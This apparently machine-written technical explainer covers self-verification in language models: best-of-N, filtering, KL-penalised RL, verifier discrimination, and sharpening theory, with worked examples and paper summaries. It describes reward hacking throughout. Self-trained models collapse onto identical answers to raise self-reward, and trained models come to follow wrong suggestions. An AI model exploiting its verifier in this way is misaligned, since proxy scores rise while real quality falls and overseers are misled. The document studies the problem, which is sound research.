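# When self-verification improves a language model and when the model exploits its own verifier

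## Self-verification, improvement and exploitation defined

In self-verification, a language model scores its own answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Developers use the model's scores to choose which answer a user sees or to train the model further. They do this mostly because human graders are slow and expensive, but also because some problems have no known right answer to grade against. The danger is that the model's answers can get higher scores without being any better.

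### The loop

Most methods of this kind follow three steps, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out formally. First, the model acts as the generator and produces several answers to one prompt. The same model then acts as the verifier and scores each answer. Finally, the developer either returns a high-scoring answer or updates the model to make such answers more probable. After an update, the developer can repeat the steps with the updated model.

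The answers have to differ, or there is nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt.

A developer can score an answer by asking the model whether the answer is correct and taking the probability the model gives to the word "Correct", or by asking for a mark from 1 to 10 after some written reasoning. A developer can also score the answer without a second question, using the log-probability the model gave it or the share of the model's other answers that agree with it. Any score that comes from the model alone is a self-reward.

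### True quality and the proxy score

True quality is whatever the developer wants from an answer. For a maths problem that is correctness, and for a clinical note it might be a physician's judgement. The loop has no access to true quality, so it uses the verifier's score as a proxy.

Improvement is a rise in average true quality after the loop has run. Exploitation is a rise in the proxy score while true quality stays flat or falls. The usual term for exploitation in the literature is "reward hacking", which some papers define more narrowly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires true quality to fall beyond some threshold while the proxy score keeps rising.

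Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in training, high proxy scores tend to go with quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model toward unusual answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and for these answers a high score no longer reliably indicates quality.

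A single training run can show both improvement and exploitation. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded every solution that agreed with the most common final answer. On a training set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with a real answer key. It peaked at around 400 to 600 training steps and later collapsed, while the self-reward rose sharply. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer whatever the question, so its solutions easily agreed with each other. This pattern is common. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that self-generated rewards can help on small problem sets and collapse in long training on large ones.

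### Three ways to apply selection pressure

Selection pressure is how strongly the loop favours high-scoring answers. A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is enough to compare the main ways of applying it. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
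| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average true quality is 0.743. The score looks sensible on the two common answers, ranking A above B, but it also ranks C, the rare and worst answer, very slightly above A.

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4, the winner is A about 86% of the time, and average quality rises to 0.844. With N = 100, the sample contains at least one C 87% of the time. C wins whenever it is present, so average quality drops to 0.466. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

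Fine-tuning on accepted answers changes the model itself. The developer sets a threshold, discards every answer that scores below it, and trains the model to make the remaining answers more probable. If the training works perfectly, the new model is the old one restricted to accepted answers, with the probabilities scaled up to sum to one. A threshold of 0.5 removes B and raises average quality to 0.880, but a threshold of 0.63 also removes A, leaving only C and an average quality of 0.4. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses a variant that trains on the best-of-N winners, so the extra sampling is done once, during training, instead of for every question.

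Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. Each update makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Without a constraint, the optimal model always gives the top-scoring answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old probability. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when the new model often gives answers that were very unlikely under the old model. If the new model gives any probability to an answer whose old probability was exactly zero, the divergence is infinite, so no finite reward can make the new model produce such an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points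 out that language models rarely assign an exact zero, but that the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. This is why coverage, the probability that the starting model already gives to good answers, matters so much in the theory.

### The tilted distribution

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a positive number that the developer picks. The best possible solution has a simple form:

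new probability = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of the old distribution. A small β means a weak penalty and hence strong selection pressure. (Some papers put β in the numerator, and there a large β means strong pressure.)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. For any candidate model, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the candidate and the tilted distribution. The term β log Z does not depend on the candidate, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

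Take the three answers with β = 0.1. The factors exp(score / β) are exp(6.2) ≈ 493 for A, exp(4.8) ≈ 122 for B and exp(6.4) ≈ 602 for C. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives about 241, 60 and 12, which sum to Z ≈ 313. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.771, 0.190 and 0.038. The same calculation with smaller values of β fills in the rest of this table:

| β | A | B | C | Average score | Average true quality | KL from start |
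|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

The average score keeps rising as β falls. True quality also rises while the tilt is mostly moving probability from B to A, which the score ranks correctly. Once B has almost no probability left, the tilt mostly moves probability from A to C, and true quality falls because the score wrongly ranks C above A. C's score is only 0.02 higher, but the tilt multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.02 / β), which is 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.005.

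A spot check of the verifier could easily miss the problem, because a sample of ten answers from the starting model contains no C 82% of the time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies the general case, where a judge agrees with experts on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. In its experiments, correcting the judge with expert labels on typical answers did not stop the exploitation.

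Training algorithms only approximate the tilt by sampling, because computing Z for a real language model would require summing over every possible answer.

### Verifiers that say yes or no

Many verifiers only accept or reject. Two rates then describe their errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Discrimination is the difference between them:

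D = TPR − FPR

D is Youden's index, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) writes as J. A perfect verifier has D = 1. At D = 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information. When D is negative, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then TPR is 0.9, FPR is 0.3 and D is 0.6. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for D here, because a verifier that accepted every answer would be right 60% of the time but have a D of zero.

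Gupta and Joshi measured verifier errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker with an answer key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives D ≈ 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives D ≈ 0.50. Because D is an average over a particular collection of answers, it does not show whether the false acceptances are random or follow a pattern that the generator could learn to reproduce.

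### Where the improvement could come from

If the verifier is just the generator again, it is puzzling that the loop could improve anything. A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to forbid it. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the theorem out for self-training. Let X stand for the facts that make answers right or wrong, and Z for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (This Z has nothing to do with the constant in the tilt.) The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing the weights would reduce one's uncertainty about X. In a closed loop the next weights depend only on text that the current weights generated, plus randomness unrelated to X. It follows that

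I(X; next Z) ≤ I(X; current Z)

So each round can at best preserve what the weights carry about the facts.

The usual answer, which Huang and colleagues develop, is that the theorem is true but doesn't settle the matter, because it limits information and the user cares about how often the model gives a good answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and six different wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. The right answer is already the most likely one, but a user who asks once gets it only 40% of the time. A loop that moves all the probability onto the most likely answer raises accuracy to 100% without adding information about X. If the most likely answer is wrong, the same loop lowers accuracy to zero. On this view, the model has "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract by sampling, and the gain is computational.

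Whether self-verification improves a model depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. Huang and colleagues give an example where it is. Computing the probability that a language model assigns to a given answer is easy, but finding the model's most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Song and colleagues measure the advantage of checking directly, as a "generation-verification gap".

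Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of a board game already contain all of its strategy. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman play from the rules alone, and it seems wrong to say that it learned nothing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes such gains more conservatively, saying that the total information stays fixed but a procedure with limited resources can now reach more of it.

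Li and colleagues hold the stricter view that lasting improvement needs a signal from outside the model's current state, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a fixed rubric. They report repeatedly training a judge model on its own earlier verdicts while keeping the answers it judged the same. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it rejected nearly everything.

The two positions are compatible, because accuracy can rise a lot while information stays constant or even shrinks slightly. However, Li and colleagues count frozen judges among the outside signals, and if the frozen judge is a copy of the starting model, everything in the loop still derives from the starting weights. Freezing the judge can prevent the kind of drift they saw, but it cannot raise the information above its starting level.

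Checking is also not always easier than generating. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The evidence on language models is mixed too. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that, for several models, asking the model to check its own answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than their average log-probability did. Much of that advantage disappeared when the self-check was compared with summed log-probability, which needs no second pass, and in one test setting the self-check was inconsistent across models. A tentative explanation in the paper is that a model may detect that its reasoning was fragile but not that a fluent answer is false.

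## One round of filtering with an imperfect verifier

Filtering can help even when the verifier is poor. For a single round, an exact condition determines whether it helps, regardless of how the model and the verifier work internally.

### The covariance identity

For a fixed prompt, let u(y) be the true quality of an answer y. The loop multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w(y), which depends on the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A filter sets w(y) to 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, while the exponential tilt sets it to exp(score / β) for every answer.

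Write E for an average over the old model's answers. The new average quality is E[wu] / E[w], so

change in average quality = E[wu] / E[w] − E[u] = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

The second step uses only the definition of covariance, Cov(w, u) = E[wu] − E[w]E[u]. Since E[w] is positive, one round helps on this prompt exactly when better answers tend to get larger weights.

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, whose average quality starts at 0.743, the covariance between weight and quality can be positive or negative, depending on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removes B, so E[w] = 0.51 and E[wu] = 0.449. The covariance is 0.449 − 0.51 × 0.743 ≈ 0.070, and dividing by 0.51 gives a gain of 0.137. A threshold of 0.63 leaves only C, so the covariance is about −0.007, and dividing by E[w] = 0.02 gives a loss of 0.343. This loss occurs even though the score covaries positively with quality in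 this model, so a positive correlation between score and quality does not guarantee a gain. A gain requires the weights, which depend on the threshold, to covary positively with quality.

The identity also explains why a rising score is weak evidence of better quality. If u is the score itself, and a higher score never gets a smaller weight, then the covariance between weight and score cannot be negative. The average score therefore rises or stays the same, whether or not quality improves.

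Any other property of an answer, such as its length or tone, can take the place of u. Biologists know this relation as the Price equation, after George Price, who used it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and test it on a small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with another person's suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The covariances, summed over training, closely matched the measured change. Following suggestions had correlated with being correct, so the reward for correctness strengthened both.

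### Yes-or-no verdicts

Now let quality be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the verifier simply accept or reject. Call the model's accuracy on the prompt a. The verifier's acceptance rate is

q = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

A share a × TPR of all answers is both correct and accepted, so the covariance is a × TPR − a × q. Substituting for q turns this into a(1 − a)D, and therefore

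gain = a(1 − a)D / q

The accuracy after filtering is the precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which equals a × TPR / q. Subtracting the original accuracy, a, gives the gain from filtering, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls verifier gain.

Suppose the model's accuracy a is 0.3, TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.4. Out of 100 answers, 30 are correct, and the verifier accepts 24 of them. It also accepts 28 of the 70 wrong ones. Precision is therefore 24/52, or about 0.46, which is a gain of about 0.16. The formula gives the same gain, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.52 ≈ 0.16. The model improves even though more than half of the accepted answers are wrong.

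The sign of the gain depends only on D. The factor a(1 − a) is the variance of correctness, which is largest at a = 0.5 and falls to zero when the model is always right or always wrong on the prompt. The size of the gain depends on the acceptance rate too. A stricter verifier with TPR = 0.5 and FPR = 0.1 also has D = 0.4, but its precision is 0.68 instead of 0.46. It accepts only 22% of the answers and rejects half of the correct ones.

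Drawing more answers cannot push accuracy above the precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a developer who draws N answers and returns a random accepted one. If a prompt with no accepted answer counts as a failure, the chance of success is

precision × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

In the example, this is 0.24 for one draw, 0.41 for three and 0.45 for five, and it never exceeds 0.46. With ten draws, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 97%, but the verifier cannot reliably identify which answers are correct.

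### Why the condition must hold within each prompt

The TPR and FPR in the formula apply to a single prompt. A filter chooses among answers to the same prompt, and the user wants an answer to every prompt, so the overall gain is the average of the gains on each prompt. Developers usually measure TPR and FPR over a whole collection of prompts, and these pooled rates can be badly misleading.

Take two equally common prompts. The model is right 90% of the time on the first and 10% of the time on the second. The verifier accepts 90% of answers to the first and 10% of answers to the second, whether they are right or wrong. With 100 answers to each prompt, the counts are:

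| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Both | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

Filtering leaves accuracy unchanged at 90% on the easy prompt, where 81 of the 90 accepted answers are correct, and at 10% on the hard prompt, where 1 of the 10 accepted answers is correct. The verifier accepts more answers to the easy prompt, but it does not distinguish correct from incorrect answers to either prompt. Pooling the two prompts hides this. The pooled TPR is 0.82 and the pooled FPR is 0.18, so D appears to be 0.64 and the formula predicts a rise in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.82.

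A developer who trains on the accepted answers could easily miss this, because 82% of them are correct. That share is high only because 90 of the 100 answers are for the easy prompt. A model that learns this set perfectly gives the same mix of right and wrong answers to each prompt as before.

Pooling can also make a useful verifier look harmful. Suppose the two accuracies are unchanged, but the verifier has TPR 0.3 and FPR 0.1 on the easy prompt, and TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.7 on the hard one. D is 0.2 on each prompt, so filtering helps on both. The pooled D is −0.28 because the verifier accepts both correct and incorrect answers more often on the hard prompt, where most answers are wrong.

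In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) showed that well-calibrated ratings can still be poor at picking out the correct answer to a question. They had nine models from 2024 rate their own answers in several ways and used the ratings as weights in a vote among answers to the same question. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the best-calibrated ratings, meaning that stated confidence matched average accuracy most closely. Yet these ratings put the correct answer above a wrong one to the same question in only 52% of pairs, and weighting by them required just 10% fewer samples than an ordinary vote. The probability the model gave to the rating 1 was less well calibrated, but it ranked 62% of pairs correctly and required 46% fewer samples.

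Newer models show a similar weakness when the score is their certainty about each next word. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared four such scores on five reasoning models, using competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Every score predicted which questions a model tended to get right better than it distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at distinguishing answers to the same question. The drop was smaller for a verifier of software fixes that Iyengar tested, which scored a correct fix above a wrong one 79% of the time across all tasks and 75% of the time within a task.

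### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues build their account of self-improvement on the gain from reweighting. Let J(f) be the average true quality of model f over all prompts and answers. If g is the verifier and f[w] is f after reweighting by g's scores, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

This is the covariance formula averaged over prompts. In their example, a model writes five answers to a word problem, and three are correct. The verifier accepts two correct answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points.

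A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest possible gain on that prompt, then averages over prompts. For the verifier with a = 0.3 and a gain of 0.16, the largest possible gain is 0.7, so the relative gap is about 0.23.

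They name three requirements for improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, which rules out always taking the most probable next word. Verification must be informative, and a positive correlation between weight and quality on every prompt is enough to make the gap positive. Finally, training must reproduce the reweighted distribution faithfully. If the average quality of the trained model differs from that of f[w] by at most ε, then

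J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

With a gap of 0.16 and an ε of 0.05, training raises accuracy by at least 0.11. The bound is useful because it distinguishes a verifier that gives no useful signal from training that fails to learn from a good signal.

If a verifier's weights correlate negatively with quality, the developer could still use it by reversing its preferences. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of answers with known quality is enough to choose the direction. That information has to come from outside the loop, because the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the correlation is positive or negative.

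### What Song and colleagues measured

The experiments tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are dated. All the main experiments used base models, which have only learned to predict text, because later training might already include some self-improvement. The model generated 128 answers per prompt and judged each one once. The experiments scored answers by the probability of the word "Correct", by written marks, and by a knockout tournament in which the model compared answers in pairs.

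The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Here are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family, in percent:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, keeping marks of 8 or more | Relative gap, same filter | Gap, using the probability of "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
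| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 | −5.6 |
| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | −2.0 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 4.8 |

The gains are small. Filtering by the verifier's written marks helped every model but the smallest, while filtering by the probability of "Correct" sometimes helped more and sometimes made the model noticeably worse.

Song and colleagues' best-known finding is that, with a stable method such as written marks, the relative gap grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap shows no such trend and stays near two points in this table from 4 billion parameters upward, so much of the relative growth occurs because larger models have fewer errors left to remove. The relative trend also failed in two of the three model families they tested after instruction training, which is the kind of model most people use.

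They also concluded that small models cannot improve themselves, and reported that the gaps were zero or negative for nearly all verification methods in three small models. Their detailed GSM8K results clearly support this only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, where six of eight filters lowered accuracy. Most gaps were positive for Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, though often under one point.

When one model judged another's answers, filtering improved accuracy more if the verifier was stronger and less if the generator was stronger. With answers scored by the probability the verifier gave to "Correct", filtering with the largest Qwen-2 model raised the smallest model's accuracy by 25 points. Filtering with the smallest model lowered the largest model's accuracy by 4 points.

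Filtering gave little or no gain on some tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than half a point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or did not, so checking the answer adds little. More surprisingly, most models gained nothing on 4-by-4 sudoku, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving a puzzle. The exceptions were among the largest models, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, whose accuracy rose 17 points from 9%. They guess that most models check sudoku poorly because pre-training data contains many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking sudoku.

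### Repeating the round

Song and colleagues then trained the Qwen-1.5 models on their own accepted answers and repeated the process. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for large and small models. When they filtered by the probability of "Correct", the gap was near zero after one round.

Gains can stop after one round even if the verifier never changes. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a model trained perfectly on the accepted answers produces nothing for it to reject. TPR and FPR are then both 1, so D in the gain formula is zero and accuracy stays at the first round's precision. A verifier that made new random errors each time would keep raising accuracy.

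The trained models also gave less varied answers. Pass@k, a standard measure, is the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. After each round it rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model answered more reliably but found a correct answer to fewer questions when given many attempts. This loss occurred when a stronger but imperfect model did the filtering, but not when the true answers were used. This suggests that false acceptances caused the loss by training the model to concentrate on a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on some questions.

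In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than their gap because training also taught them to put the final answer in the format the test required. Comparing accuracy before and after training would therefore have overstated how much the verifier helped.

### What later work found

Early saturation is common but not universal. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model trained on its own filtered attempts at rewriting formal proofs made most of its progress in the first two or three rounds, then levelled off or got worse. But in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept improving on every benchmark for nine rounds, though the gains shrank.

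There is also no fixed model size below which self-improvement fails. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions without answers. Each model wrote several solutions per question and checked them in three ways, repeating each check up to five times. Lee and Liang kept only the solutions that passed every check. Training on these raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.0 points on one maths competition and 6.7 on another. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model improved, though less consistently. On programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model got worse after training on unfiltered solutions but improved after training on filtered ones, which is good evidence that the filter mattered. When the model wrote few solutions per question, stricter checking could backfire by leaving too little to train on.

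Other small models did fail. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model rejected too many correct solutions and often changed right answers to wrong ones when revising. A 4-billion-parameter model improved itself on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. Models of 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true answers.

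A model's size is generally a poor guide to how well it verifies answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, self-checking became more reliable from the 1.5- to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was less reliable than the larger Qwen model. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in newer reasoning models, including Qwen3. They measured something different from Lee and Liang, whose results seem to conflict with theirs. Lu and colleagues used a single verdict per answer and did no training, while Lee and Liang required unanimous verdicts from repeated checks, which is stricter, and also trained the model, which can bring benefits of its own. Getting better at solving problems doesn't necessarily make a model better at checking answers either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026)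 reports that training a model to solve problems did not improve its self-verification, while training it to verify also made it a better solver.

In the strongest challenge to the older results, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer themselves, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognise it. The gap between the two abilities usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real facts, with a gap on thinly covered topics and little or none on well-covered ones.

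For example, GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. By the gain formula, filtering at these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. The real gain could be far smaller, because the rates are pooled over many games and the wrong scores were altered versions of the true ones. A filter would face the model's own mistakes, which the model may be more likely to accept. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering or self-training, so it remains open whether a model can use this gap between answering and checking to correct its own factual answers.

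## Training a model toward its own most likely answers

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability that the starting model gives to an answer y:

self-reward(y) = log p(y)

Huang and colleagues build a theory of sharpening around this score. Sharpening means moving probability toward the answers that the starting model already scores highest, which here are its most likely answers. They prove how many samples a developer needs to train a model to produce its most likely answer, but they assume that this answer is a good one.

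### The sharpened model

The top answer to a prompt is the one the starting model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the top answer with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, it must give the top answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

In practice δ only has to be below one half, because greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, will then produce the top answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. No factor is larger than 1, so if the product is above one half, every factor is too. Each word of the top answer is therefore more likely than all the alternatives combined, so greedy decoding picks it.

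Greedy decoding can miss a model's most likely answer when that answer has a probability below one half. Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 60% of the time and with "Let" 40% of the time. After "First" it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each of those complete answers has probability 0.2. After "Let" it has only one, so that answer has probability 0.4 and is the most likely. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks "First", the more likely first word.

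### Raising probabilities to a power

With log p(y) as the reward, the tilted distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for becomes

new probability = p(y) × exp(log p(y) / β) / Z = p(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z

so it raises every answer's probability to a power and rescales. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from this "power distribution" without any training. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that the two methods therefore have the same target.

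Take three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and let β = 1/3, which gives an exponent of 4. The fourth powers are 0.0256, 0.0150 and 0.0039, which sum to 0.0445. Dividing by the sum gives about 0.58, 0.34 and 0.09. Other exponents give:

| Exponent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average self-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | −1.08 |
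| 2 | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.181 | −1.05 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.337 | 0.088 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.207 | 0.007 | −0.95 |
| 20 | 0.935 | 0.065 | 0.000 | −0.92 |

If the first answer is correct, an exponent of 4 raises accuracy from 40% to 58%, and an exponent of 20 raises it to 94%. If the third answer is correct instead, the same exponents lower accuracy from 25% to 9% and to almost zero. For each exponent, the self-reward rises by the same amount whichever answer is correct.

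If the second answer is the correct one, accuracy rises very slightly and then falls, so mild sharpening can help on a prompt where strong sharpening hurts. An answer gains probability only while its log-probability is above the current average. The second answer's log-probability is −1.05, which is above the average at the start but below it by exponent 4. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that as the exponent increases, average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-probability under the current tilted distribution. This is the condition for one round of filtering, applied to a very small step.

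Sharpening whole answers also differs from sampling at a low temperature, which raises each next-word probability to a power and rescales one word at a time. In the example with "First" and "Let", an exponent of 4 gives "First" a probability of 0.84 when applied to the first word, but gives the "Let" answer a probability of 0.84 when applied to whole answers. Tomihari and Sato show that the difference between the two methods depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible continuations of each word. A word-by-word rule that ignores those continuations cannot reproduce the power distribution in general.

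Sharpening can also favour a less likely final result. If all three "First" answers in the example reach the same result, that result has 60% of the probability, but sharpening still favours the single "Let" answer. A vote among final results would favour the result shared by the "First" answers.

### Coverage and the cost of fine-tuning

A developer has to find a model's most likely answers before training the model on them. Huang and colleagues assume that the developer can only sample answers from the starting model and look up their probabilities. Their fine-tuning algorithm trains the model on the best-of-N winner for each of n prompts, which requires sampling n × N answers.

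If the top answer has probability p, the chance of missing it in N draws is (1 − p)^N. About ln(1/ρ)/p draws are enough to find it with probability at least 1 − ρ. For a 95% chance, that means 8 draws if p = 0.4 and 300 if p = 0.01.

The coverage coefficient C summarises this difficulty over all prompts:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(top answer)

A large C means poor coverage, and the prompts with unlikely top answers contribute most to it. Suppose the top answer has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.01 on the other half. The average probability of the top answer is then about 0.26, but C = (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

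Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the best of N produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model with a number of samples proportional to

C × log|Π| / (δ × ε²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of different models that the training could produce, which the theory treats as finite. One factor of 1/ε comes from the search. By Markov's inequality, 1/p is larger than C/ε on at most a share ε of prompts, so roughly C/ε draws per prompt find the top answer on the rest. The remaining factor, 1/(δε), comes from the number of prompts needed for training to carry over to new ones.

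They also prove that no algorithm limited to sampling answers and looking up their probabilities can do much better in every case. The lower bound is C × log|Π| / ε², again up to logarithmic factors, so it matches the number of samples fine-tuning needs except for the factor 1/δ. The proof uses a model that has only one answer to most prompts. On a share of prompts proportional to ε, however, the model has a number of answers proportional to C/ε, and one of them is about twice as likely as each of the others. A developer who draws the same number of answers for every prompt draws most of them for easy prompts, but still needs enough on each hard prompt to find the most likely answer among many.

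The developer can avoid this waste by deciding when to stop as the answers come in. Huang and colleagues stop once the number of draws reaches log(2/δ) divided by the highest probability seen so far. With δ = 0.1, the developer stops after 8 draws if the best answer so far has probability 0.4, but continues to 300 if it has only 0.01. The chance of stopping without having seen the top answer is at most δ/2. With this rule, the total number of draws scales with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

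The fine-tuning theorem also assumes that the model can represent the distribution it is trained to copy. Huang and colleagues construct a small model with two-word answers for which this assumption fails, because no setting of its weights gives the top answer a probability above one half.

Good coverage is a strong assumption for long answers. If an answer has 200 words and each has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a developer would need more than a billion draws to expect to see it once. Huang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that coverage may be good in practice, because the models they tested usually found a correct answer within 50 attempts, and did so on 82% of questions for the weakest combination of model and task. But they counted an attempt as correct if it reached the right result in any wording, while C depends on the probability of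 one exact text. Some versions of the theorems allow any answer nearly as likely as the top one. These versions need less coverage, but those answers must still have a reasonable total probability.

### Reinforcement learning and the margin

The reinforcement-learning version needs only two answers per prompt. The developer trains the model so that the new odds between the two answers equal the old odds raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With an exponent of 4, the odds of the first answer in the table against the second rise from 1.14 to 1.71.

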